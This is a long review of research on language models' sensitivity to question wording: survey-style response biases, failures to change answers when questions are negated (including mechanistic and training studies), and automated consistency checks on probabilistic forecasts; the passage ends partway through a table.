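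Wording also affects people's answers. People tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. People are also more willing to say that a government should not allow something than that it should forbid it, although the two mean the same thing.

Researchers usually find order and wording effects by giving two groups of people different versions of a question. This method shows how answers shift across a group, but not how many individuals would contradict themselves. The comparable figure for a model is therefore the shift in its answers between the two versions, measured over many samples.

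### Five human biases and three kinds of typo

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, using opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They altered the questions in five ways that earlier studies had found to change people's answers.

| Change to the question | What people tend to do | Question pairs |
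|---|---|---|
| Turn a choice into a statement to agree with | Agree more often | 176 |
| Ask about forbidding instead of not allowing | Support the ban less often | 40 |
| Reverse the options | Favour whatever is now at the top | 271 |
| Add "don't know" to a scale with a middle option | Split between the two if they have no view | 126 |
| Remove the middle option from a scale | Stay near the middle | 126 |

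The remaining 1,839 of the 2,578 pairs changed only the spelling. One change occasionally replaced a letter with a random one, another swapped two letters inside each longer word, and a third scrambled all the letters of a word except the first and last. Tjuatja and colleagues expected these changes to have no effect on people.

The researchers tested nine models from 2023: the base and chat versions of Llama 2 in three sizes, another fine-tuned version of the largest Llama 2 called Solar, and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each model answered each version of a question 50 times at a temperature of 1. They then calculated the average shift for each type of change and tested whether it differed from zero.

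No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's for all five biases, and the spelling changes significantly shifted every model's answers. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but the spelling changes still shifted its answers on three of the five sets of questions. Larger models were not consistently more human-like than smaller ones.

A statistically significant shift can be small, and the evidence about people is indirect. On spelling, Tjuatja and colleagues cite work on how people recognise scrambled words and how software copes with misspelled text, but this work doesn't show that people give the same survey answers when the questions are scrambled. One of the altered questions asks whether citizens "sluhod be aewolld to piolt derons". A respondent who struggles to read that might put less effort into choosing an answer.

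The forbid/allow test is also weak. It has only 40 pairs, and in the example that Tjuatja and colleagues give, the two versions differ in much more than the verb, since one calls voting a privilege and the other calls it a fundamental right.

People who are sure of their opinions are less affected by changes of order and wording, but Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's uncertainty and how much its answers shifted. Ok and colleagues found that answers change mostly when a model is nearly undecided. The two results seem to conflict, but the studies measured uncertainty differently, and Ok and colleagues used questions with a right answer.

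### What post-training changes

The chat versions of Llama 2 generally reacted less than the base versions to the changes that affect people, especially changes of wording. Removing or adding a middle option was an exception. The chat versions reacted more to changes of spelling. A spelling change had a significant effect on both versions in 27 comparisons, and the effect was larger in the chat version in 21 of them. On average it was 68% larger.

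A base model and its chat version share an architecture and initial training, so this difference must come from post-training. Llama 2's post-training consisted of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Solar had only instruction tuning, and Tjuatja and colleagues saw no clear effect from it, which makes reinforcement learning the likelier cause. The evidence is limited because there were only three pairs of base and chat models, and Solar learned from different examples. Post-training can't be the only cause of the reaction to typos, because the base models reacted too.

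Post-training might have this effect by making a model's answers less varied. If a chat model gives the same answer 48 times out of 50, a typo that changes its preferred option may change nearly all 50 answers. A base model that spreads its answers over four options would shift less. Williams and colleagues note that models' survey answers vary less than people's, particularly after instruction tuning, but none of these studies tested whether this lower variation explains the typo results.

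A newer experiment links post-training to another difference from people. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had about 500 people per task and 11 open models rate the same short descriptions of individuals. Survey researchers use such descriptions because people answer less guardedly than when asked directly about a social group. The models' answers did not become less guarded. For example, people in Germany were least willing to be socially close to someone unemployed, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B rated unemployed people most favourably. Weeber and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause, because instruction-tuned models had a particularly strong tendency to give socially desirable answers.

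### The pull of the letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to survey 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They shuffled the answers and measured how much more often than chance a model chose the one labelled A. Every model had a substantial preference for A, and the preference was strongest in the smallest models. Instruction tuning made little difference, so this bias, unlike the stronger reaction to typos, doesn't seem to come from post-training.

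A was always the first option in that test, so the preference for A could have been the same as people's preference for the top of a written list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters too, as Zheng and colleagues did. The preference for A persisted and tended to be stronger than the preference for the first option, particularly in the smaller models. People's bias is towards a place in the list, so it would not follow the letter A to other positions. This second test covered only older open models, such as GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA.

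The order and labels had a large effect on the answers. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each base model's answers over the possible orders, the answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question. One question asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. Most people answer no, but the base models were about equally likely to answer yes or no. GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

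This comparison exaggerates the difference between the model and people, though. Someone filling in a census form knows whether she has recently given birth, while the model has no particular person to describe, so an even split is a reasonable answer. Asking people the same questions about a stranger would be a fairer comparison.

### A preference for later options

Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine newer models, of which the largest were Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024). They used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and asked each version of a question 25 times. Reversing the order of the options showed that all nine models favoured whichever came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first.

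Rupprecht and colleagues compare this to people's preference for late options in spoken surveys. The direction matches, but the models received the questions as text, and people favour early options in text. Unlike a listener, a model can still attend to every earlier option when it answers, although it arguably resembles a listener in processing the options in order.

When "very important" moved from the top of a five-point scale to the bottom, its label also changed from 1 to 5, so the models may have favoured the highest number as well as the last place.

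Williams and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. They reversed the answer scale for half of the samples, then converted all the answers to a common scale from 0 to 1. The order shifted the average by about 0.20 towards the later options, or 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale. The shift appeared both when they told the model to answer as a member of a group, such as conservatives, and when they used versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from such groups. They therefore attribute the shift to the underlying model, and suggest that the model's small size may explain why it was so large.

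Training on people's survey answers doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In a pilot with 256 simulated respondents, *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) found that the answers of models fine-tuned this way still shifted when the option labels were reversed. A new training method reduced the average shift by only about 9%.

Rupprecht and colleagues also tested typos. Larger models' answers changed less, but replacing letters still affected all nine models. The main measure counts a question as stable only if the 25 answers have exactly the same distribution before and after the change. Sampling noise alone can change the distribution, so the measure overstates the effect of typos, especially in the small models, whose answers varied most. Typos also lowered the accuracy of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Brittlebench*.

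### Do models tend to agree?

Braun argues that Tjuatja and colleagues' test of acquiescence used unsuitable wording. The test's statements began with phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree", and a "yes" or "no" to a negative question can be ambiguous. Braun instead gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 classification questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition, and asked each question as a neutral choice between two options and in several yes/no forms.

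The table shows how often the models accepted the statement in English, calculated from Braun's counts. In the last column, an answer of "no" counts as accepting the statement.

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it...?" | "Do you agree...?" | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
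| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

People's bias would raise these figures above the neutral ones, but all of them fell below them. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the last column doesn't support that. If GPT-4o had kept to its neutral choices, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" questions 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. Braun compares the 1,476 with the number of times the model rejected the statement in the neutral version, and so reports an increase. The counts fit better with the models becoming more likely to reject the statement, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no".

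The neutral version always listed the accepting option first, so a preference for the first option may have inflated the figures in the first column. These questions also have right answers, and some of the extra rejections were correct. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", and that extreme preferences persist in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models. People's tendency to agree is therefore a poor guide to which answer a particular model will favour.

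### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave people and models the same questions with the same changes of order, labels and spelling. The human results come from earlier surveys, and the tests of order and typos that compared models with people used models from 2024 or earlier. Order had almost no effect on GPT-6.1-sol's answers to exam questions, but that is weak evidence about opinion questions, where no answer is correct and a model may have only a weak preference.

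According to Tjuatja and colleagues, Webson and Pavlick found in 2022 that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and assumed that people would not. A later experiment on people disproved the assumption.

Weeber and colleagues show that a matched experiment is practical. They reversed the rating scale only for the models, but the same design could also reverse it for half the people. Shuffling the labels and adding typos would test the other two effects directly.

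The order of the options shifts people's answers too, so models' sensitivity to order appears to have a human analogue. The direction of the shift matches only partly, because models that favour the last written option behave like people who hear a list, not people who read one. Some models also prefer a particular letter even after it has moved from the top of the list, and this preference has no known counterpart in these surveys. The shifts caused by typos may also have no human counterpart, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from people reading words, not answering questions.

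## Why do models fail to change their answer when a question is negated?

Unlike reordering the options or misspelling a word, adding "not" to a question should change a model's answer, but models often give the same answer anyway. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" both when asked for the capital of Spain and when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

Models can also accept both a statement and its negation. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B (2023) answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

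Neither a literal nor a rhetorical reading of the negated prompts makes all the model's answers consistent. "Is an albatross not an organism?" is sometimes a rhetorical way of suggesting that it is one, which would make "true" a sensible reply. But the same model answered "false" when the statement was that an albatross is not a living thing. Read rhetorically, that answer denies that an albatross is a living thing, which the model had accepted elsewhere.

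A model can give the same completion when a prompt is negated without accepting contradictory statements. *Say What You Mean!* (2023) found that models often failed to write valid sentences from negative knowledge, such as the fact that lions don't live in the ocean, but could correctly answer yes/no questions about the same facts. Most research on the mechanism concerns repeated answers.

### From BERT to GPT-3

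Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts. BERT-Large (2018) completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and its answers implied that a beagle both is and is not a type of dog. On most of the sets of facts they tested, its first choice was the same with and without "not" for 13% to 54% of the sentences. The models could not decline to answer, so they had to fill the blank even when they had learned nothing relevant.

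Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in the training text, but their own experiment suggests that rarity is not the whole explanation. They trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so that a subject described as "good" was also "not bad". The model memorised both kinds of sentence but completed only about 20% of unseen ones correctly. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the unseen ones correctly. Labelling a sentence is easier than completing it, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the model could learn what "not" does when its training required it.

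Larger models did not solve the problem at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured how much weight wrong words, such as "painkiller", had among the models' top predictions. Scores got worse with size among the GPT-Neo models (2021), and Truong and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to negation.

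A model can score well on this measure through ignorance, though. If it doesn't know that ibuprofen is a painkiller, it is unlikely to write "painkiller" with or without the "not". The same paper has better evidence that models are insensitive to negation. When the prompt first stated that ibuprofen is a medicine and then began the negated sentence, the models became much more likely to repeat "medicine". On tests of reasoning with negation, only the latest instruction-tuned models did better than chance.

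### What recent models do

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models. They took questions about facts, logical reasoning and images from six benchmarks, and negated each one with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After filtering, they had 105,048 pairs of prompts that differed only in the negation.

Each model answered the two prompts in a pair separately. If the model's original answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether the model's answer to the negated prompt was different and, if so, whether it was the right kind of answer, such as another city. On a sample, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority of three human judges 98% of the time about whether an answer was a repeat.

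| Model | Original questions right | Answer changed under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
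| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

The models repeated a correct answer after the question was negated in 37–71% of cases. The three Gemma models improved with size, the opposite of the trend in GPT-Neo. Comparisons between models are rough because each model's rate covers only the questions it first got right.

A changed answer can still be wrong. For example, a model might say that someone's occupation is footballer and then say that it is not coach. The second answer is wrong if the person also coaches. Models may therefore answer fewer negated questions correctly than these figures suggest.

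Two patterns provide evidence about the cause. Across the six open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer. If models looked up the answer and then avoided it, we would expect confidence to make repetition less common, because a model that can confidently identify the capital of Spain can also rule it out. Models also tended to give a particular answer to negated questions of each type. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, they changed their answer less often when their original answer was already that one.

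### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues studied how models process negation by examining the internal activity of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, in cases where the model had handled negation correctly. One of their methods was activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see how much the output changes. The two runs were the original question and its negated version.

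In the question "What is not the capital of Spain?", the word "not" first affects how the model processes the category words ("the capital of") in its early layers. In the middle layers, this information reaches the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Swapping the activity that flowed from the category words to the last position closed up to 21.9% of the difference in preference between the two runs, compared with only 1.3% for the direct path from "not" to the last position.

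When the information arrives, it seems to signal that the question is negated without yet specifying another answer. Yoon and colleagues calculated how negating each question changed the activity at the last position. The changes pointed in much the same direction even when the answers differed, with an average cosine similarity to the mean change of up to 0.85.

Subtracting this shared direction from the activity on negated questions made Gemma 3 12B return to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, compared with about 5% without the subtraction. The same subtraction at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B had no effect. Applying it at an earlier layer, and continuing while the model wrote its answer, moved Llama's preference about 21% of the way back to the original answer, but Qwen3.5 9B's only 5%. The evidence for a single negation direction is therefore good for Gemma and weak for Llama and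 Qwen.

In the later layers, negation changes three things. Attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain". In one such head, 36.3% of the attention was on words of this kind in the original questions, compared with 8.6% in the negated ones. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities. Finally, certain neurons promote a particular alternative, such as Paris. They tend to promote the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was.

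Yoon and colleagues tested these parts by resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values on the original question. This moved Gemma's preference 35% of the way back to the original answer, while resetting randomly chosen parts moved it about 2%. The neurons seem to work mostly by suppression. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on them, the probability of the alternative fell by about two thirds, but that of the original answer fell far more.

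### Why a confident answer survives

A push of limited strength can fail if the original answer has a large enough lead. Suppose negation lowers Madrid's score by 3 and raises Paris's by 0.5:

| | Madrid | Paris | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model, original question | 10 | 6 | Madrid |
| Confident model, negated question | 7 | 6.5 | Madrid |
| Less confident model, original question | 9 | 6 | Madrid |
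| Less confident model, negated question | 6 | 6.5 | Paris |

The push is the same for both models, but only the less confident one changes its answer. A rule that excluded the original answer would work no matter how high that answer scored. The mechanism can also push towards the wrong answer. If the neurons raise the score of Paris for questions about capital cities, they help with "What is not the capital of Spain?", but on "What is not the capital of France?" they make the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

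Yoon and colleagues found that the mechanism was still active, but weaker, when models repeated their answers. In these cases, the same head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. Strengthening the changes in selected heads and neurons reduced repetition, but Gemma 3 12B still repeated its original answer in 57.6% of the cases where it had previously failed. These heads and neurons explain some of the failures, but evidently not all.

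The heads did not supply stronger support for the original answer in the failures than in the successes. Three models showed no clear difference, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in the failures. There is good evidence that confidence correlates with repetition, but the source of the extra confidence remains unknown.

### Interference in the later layers

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure more to a separate process that undoes the model's correction for "not". They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong word. The models preferred the right word 92–97% of the time without the negation but only 45–58% of the time with it. Adding the negation shifted the balance between the two words in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs,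 but often not by enough to make the model prefer the right word.

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, letting the last position attend only to itself and the meaningless first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B (2023). They conclude that late attention heads bring back words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they report the best layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts used to measure accuracy.

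In one test, models did more than suppress the negated concept. In over 80% of cases, their middle layers promoted words related to its opposite, such as "solid" when the prompt said "not a gas". They suppressed the concept itself in just over 30%. The test was lenient, because one related word among the top ten in any of several layers was enough.

The two accounts are compatible, since a correction can be weak and also be counteracted later. Differences in the prompts may explain why Zhou and colleagues found a constructed opposite while Yoon and colleagues found a favoured alternative. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, which a model can represent as a concept, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost everything.

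The interference seems to begin in the first large training run. Zhou and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of its training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. A model that had simply not yet learned negation would have scored near 50%, so the drop suggests that OLMo 2 first learned which words go together, which made it prefer the wrong answer. That is consistent with training a model to predict text, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the training text.

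### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that negation already makes to a model's scores and enlarges it:

target scores = original scores + *β* × (negated scores − original scores)

At *β* = 1, the target is the model's current response to the negated question. The method raises *β* until another answer leads the original by as much as the original used to lead. In the example, the confident model scored Madrid 4 points above Paris. With *β* at about 2.3, Madrid's target score is 3.1 and Paris's is 7.1, so Paris leads by 4. A more confident original answer leads to a larger correction. The model then trains on these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

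The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B this way on about 15,000 pairs from one benchmark of factual questions. On new questions from that benchmark, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The next table compares ALiT with other methods on the five benchmarks not used in training. Diversity is the share of answers in each category that differ from the most common one.

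| Training | Answer changed | Right kind of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supply a replacement answer | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalise the original answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Prefer a replacement to the original | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The other methods changed more answers, but two of them often produced the wrong kind of answer. The model that learned from replacement answers came to overuse a few answers. When the original answer was also the one it gave most often to negated questions, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training.

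For ALiT, the paper's corresponding figures are 40.2% when the two matched and 67.1% when they didn't. These don't fit the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%, because an average can't be higher than both of its parts. ALiT probably reduces repetition, but it's unclear how well it deals with favourite answers. ALiT had little effect on general ability, with the average score on four standard benchmarks falling from 78.0% to 77.7%.

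ALiT strengthens the existing push but doesn't teach the model to identify and exclude the original answer. Yoon and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model still accepts both a statement and its negation, as Llama 2 did with the albatross.

### How people process "not"

Yoon and colleagues contrast the models with people, who on some accounts first think of the meaning without the negation and then use it to work out what to exclude. The evidence for these accounts comes largely from reaction times and the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before.

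*Dogs Cannot Bark* describes a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues in which people read sentences such as "a robin is not a tree" and "a robin is not a bird" and had less than a second to judge whether each was true. The N400, a brain response, was larger for "tree", even though that sentence is true. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* notes that the unrelated word also produced the larger response in sentences without "not". At this early stage, people's brains seemed to respond to how closely the words were associated and ignore the negation, much as BERT did when it completed "Birds cannot" with "fly".

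But people rarely have a reason to say that a robin is not a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, argued that earlier studies had often confused whether a sentence is true with whether it is a natural thing to say. They therefore compared natural and unnatural negations. One natural example was that travelling in Baghdad isn't very safe because of the war, and the false version replaced "safe" with "dangerous". False words produced a larger N400 than true ones in natural negations, as in sentences without negation, but not in unnatural ones.

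Later results are mixed. *Informative Use of Negation* describes an experiment in which people guessed the meanings of invented words, so being told what a word did not mean was useful. Even so, the word "not" did not affect the N400. Negation can also affect people's reactions after this early stage. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* reports that people respond faster to false negated sentences than to true ones, even when nobody has asked them whether the sentence is true.

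The models' failure has a human parallel, but in an early brain response, the N400, rather than in the person's final answer. Someone whose N400 is unaffected by the "not" in "a robin is not a tree" can still judge the sentence correctly. A model that generates reasoning tokens has a similar chance to correct itself, but BERT had to answer in one pass.

### Would people also answer "Madrid"?

Nobody has reported testing people on the questions Yoon and colleagues used. Three of the researchers checked 240 of the questions for grammar, clarity and meaning, but did not answer them. People would plausibly do better than models on "What is not the capital of Spain?", but this is an assumption.

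The paper also doesn't say whether models could reason before answering. This matters most for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, since a model that writes out "the question says *not*" would probably avoid many of the repeats. Their results may apply only to quick answers, in which case a fair comparison would give people little time too.

Many of the questions are also very odd, such as "What is never the capital of India?" and "Who is by no means the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" The filter removed 17% of the original pairs, but its instructions were to accept unusual questions if they were grammatical and clear. Someone who received such a question in a message might take the negation for a typing mistake and answer the question without it to be helpful. An assistant trained on people's ratings might have learned to do the same.

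The odd wording of negated questions may explain some of the repetition, but probably not most of it. One of the six benchmarks uses unfinished sentences instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". These are more ordinary English than "What is not the capital of Spain?", so models should have done better on them if oddness were the main problem. All eight models did worse on them than on the benchmark of factual questions. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 43.6% of the time on the sentences and 55.3% on the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 51.0% and 66.3% of the time. The two benchmarks cover different facts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

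Failures on the prompts from Zhou and colleagues are harder to explain as helpful corrections of a mistaken prompt. "An animal that cannot fly is a" has an obvious meaning and many easy completions, yet some models completed it with "bird". Treating "cannot" as a mistake would be an odd way to help, and the models named in their main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, had not been post-trained as assistants.

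## How do automated checks catch contradictory probabilities?

A model that mishandles "not" can also give contradictory probabilities. Suppose it gives a 70% probability that a bill will pass and a 50% probability that it won't. Even the vote won't show whether 70% was right, since a bill with a 70% chance can still fail. But the two probabilities should add up to 100%, and these add up to 120%, so a program can immediately detect that at least one is wrong.

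### The logic of a consistency check

Fluri and colleagues can apply a rule such as "the two probabilities must add up to 100%" without forecasting the vote. They only have to know how the questions are related, which is much easier.

Wrong answers can still be consistent. A forecaster that gave a hopeless team a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of not winning would pass a consistency check because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

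A violation shows a contradiction only if the questions are related in the way the rule requires. "Will the Democrat win?" and "Will the Republican win?" are not negations of each other if an independent could win. Fluri and colleagues therefore mostly use rules that hold without exception. They miss some errors this way, but nearly every violation they find is a real error.

### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

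In 2023, Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The models reasoned step by step before each forecast, and the researchers took the median of three runs at a temperature of zero. The table shows how often each model strongly violated a rule.

| Rule | Example | Strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Over half of US senators will be women in 2035; half or fewer will be | Sum misses 100% by over 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
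| Paraphrase | Four wordings of one question | Forecasts differ by over 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The men's 100-metre record by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 | Rank correlation with the right order below 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | A party wins the presidency; it wins the popular vote; each given the other | Two products differ by over 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A), because each product is the probability that A and B both happen.

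GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every rule except Bayes'. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve, but the evidence is thin. They tested only 51 sets of questions on Bayes' rule, so the drop in the failure rate from 68.6% to 58.8% amounts to five sets, and at a temperature of 0.5 GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. The threshold was also stricter for Bayes' rule, because the score is the square root of the difference between the products. The models usually answered in multiples of 5%, and rounding alone can make the products differ by 0.04.

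Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of GPT-3.5-turbo's strong paraphrase violations. When the researchers asked it the same question four times in identical words, its forecasts differed by more than 20 points in about 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when they paraphrased the question.

In many of its worst negation failures, GPT-3.5-turbo either ignored the "not" or reasoned correctly about the negated question and then reported the probability of the original event. GPT-4 did not make these mistakes on the same questions.

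### Generating the questions automatically

Fluri and colleagues wrote or checked many of their questions by hand. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the process in five steps:

1. *Collect base questions.* They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had language models write 1,000 more from news articles. Most events in the news did happen, so they also had GPT-4o swap in other companies or places to produce more questions with the answer "no".
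2. *Build related sets.* GPT-4o wrote negations, paraphrases and combinations of the base questions. A model also rated how relevant two questions were to each other, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
3. *Verify the relation.* Another model call rejected sets that did not fit the rule.
4. *Ask each question separately.* The forecaster never saw the related questions together, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.
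5. *Score the forecasts.* A program measured how badly each set broke its rule.

All of the base questions had known outcomes from after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

They used ten rules. The table explains five of them with an invented candidate called Lee.

| Rule | Questions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will Lee win? Will Lee not win? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
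| Consequence | Will Lee win by at least five points? Will Lee win? | The narrower event is no more probable than the broader one |
| And | Will Lee win? Will turnout exceed 60%? Will both happen? | "Both" is no more probable than either event, and no less than their sum minus 1 |
| Conditional | Will turnout exceed 60%? If it does, will Lee win? Will both happen? | P(high turnout) × P(win given high turnout) = P(both) |
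| Expected evidence | Will Lee win? Will turnout exceed 60%? Will Lee win if it does? Will Lee win if it doesn't? | Lee's overall chance is the weighted average of the two conditional chances |

For example, suppose high turnout has a probability of 60%, and Lee has a 50% chance of winning with high turnout and a 30% chance without it. The probability of both high turnout and a Lee win must then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and Lee's overall chance of winning must be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 42%. The expected evidence rule is a form of the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found a 4.5-fold difference in coherence on this law among seven frontier models.

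### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

The rules involve different numbers of questions and different arithmetic, so Paleka and colleagues compare violations using a common unit, money. They treat each forecast as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the answer is yes, then calculate how much profit a bettor could guarantee.

Suppose the forecaster gives an event 50% and its negation 60%. Exactly one of the two bets will pay $1, but together they cost $1.10, so a bettor can profit by selling both. If the prices never moved, the bettor could repeat this forever for unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which each trade moves the price. A bettor who moves a price from *f* to *p* gains ln(*p*/*f*) dollars if the answer is yes and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) dollars if it is no, where a negative value is a loss.

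The bettor moves the event's price to some *p* and the negation's price to 1 − *p*, so the new prices are consistent. The *p* that maximises the guaranteed profit gives the same total profit whether or not the event happens. If one outcome paid less, the bettor could raise the guaranteed profit by shifting *p* in that outcome's favour.

This *p* is the midpoint, in log-odds, between two probabilities for the event. The forecaster stated 50% directly, which is 0 in log-odds. By giving the negation 60%, it also implied 40%, which is −0.405. The midpoint is about −0.203, or a probability of about 45%. The bettor therefore moves the event's price from 0.50 to 0.45 and the negation's from 0.60 to 0.55:

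| Outcome | Gain on the event's price | Gain on the negation's price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | ln(0.4495/0.50) = −0.1065 | ln(0.4495/0.40) = +0.1166 | +0.010 |
| Event doesn't happen | ln(0.5505/0.50) = +0.0962 | ln(0.5505/0.60) = −0.0861 | +0.010 |

The bettor gains about one cent either way. In general, if the forecasts are *f* for the event and *g* for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

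−2 ln(√(*f*(1 − *g*)) + √((1 − *f*)*g*))

When *g* = 1 − *f*, the expression in the outer brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero.

Paleka and colleagues count a set as failing if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from probabilities of 50% and 60%. Probabilities of 50% and 51% give a profit of about 0.0001, so they pass. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) counts any deviation as a violation, which makes it harder to tell a serious contradiction from a rounding error.

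The check is stricter for forecasts near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its negation also add up to 90%, but the profit is about 0.057, more than five times as high. The first forecast implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the event and the second implies 99 to 1, a much bigger difference than between the odds implied by 50% and 40%.

### What the 2024 forecasters got wrong

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets built from forecasting-site questions and the paraphrase check on 56%. On the news questions, the rates were 52% for negation and 53% for paraphrase. The rates are comparable because both checks use the same formula, except that the negation check uses 1 − *g* in place of the paraphrase's forecast. Negating a question caused hardly more trouble than rewording it, so the negation results are weak evidence of another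 failure to handle "not". Paleka and colleagues did not measure how much o1-mini's forecasts vary when the question stays the same, so part of both rates may be noise.

They also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between the Brier score and the average violation of each rule. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 50% to everything, which follows from the arithmetic of the rules.

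| Rule | Site questions | News questions | Does always answering 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
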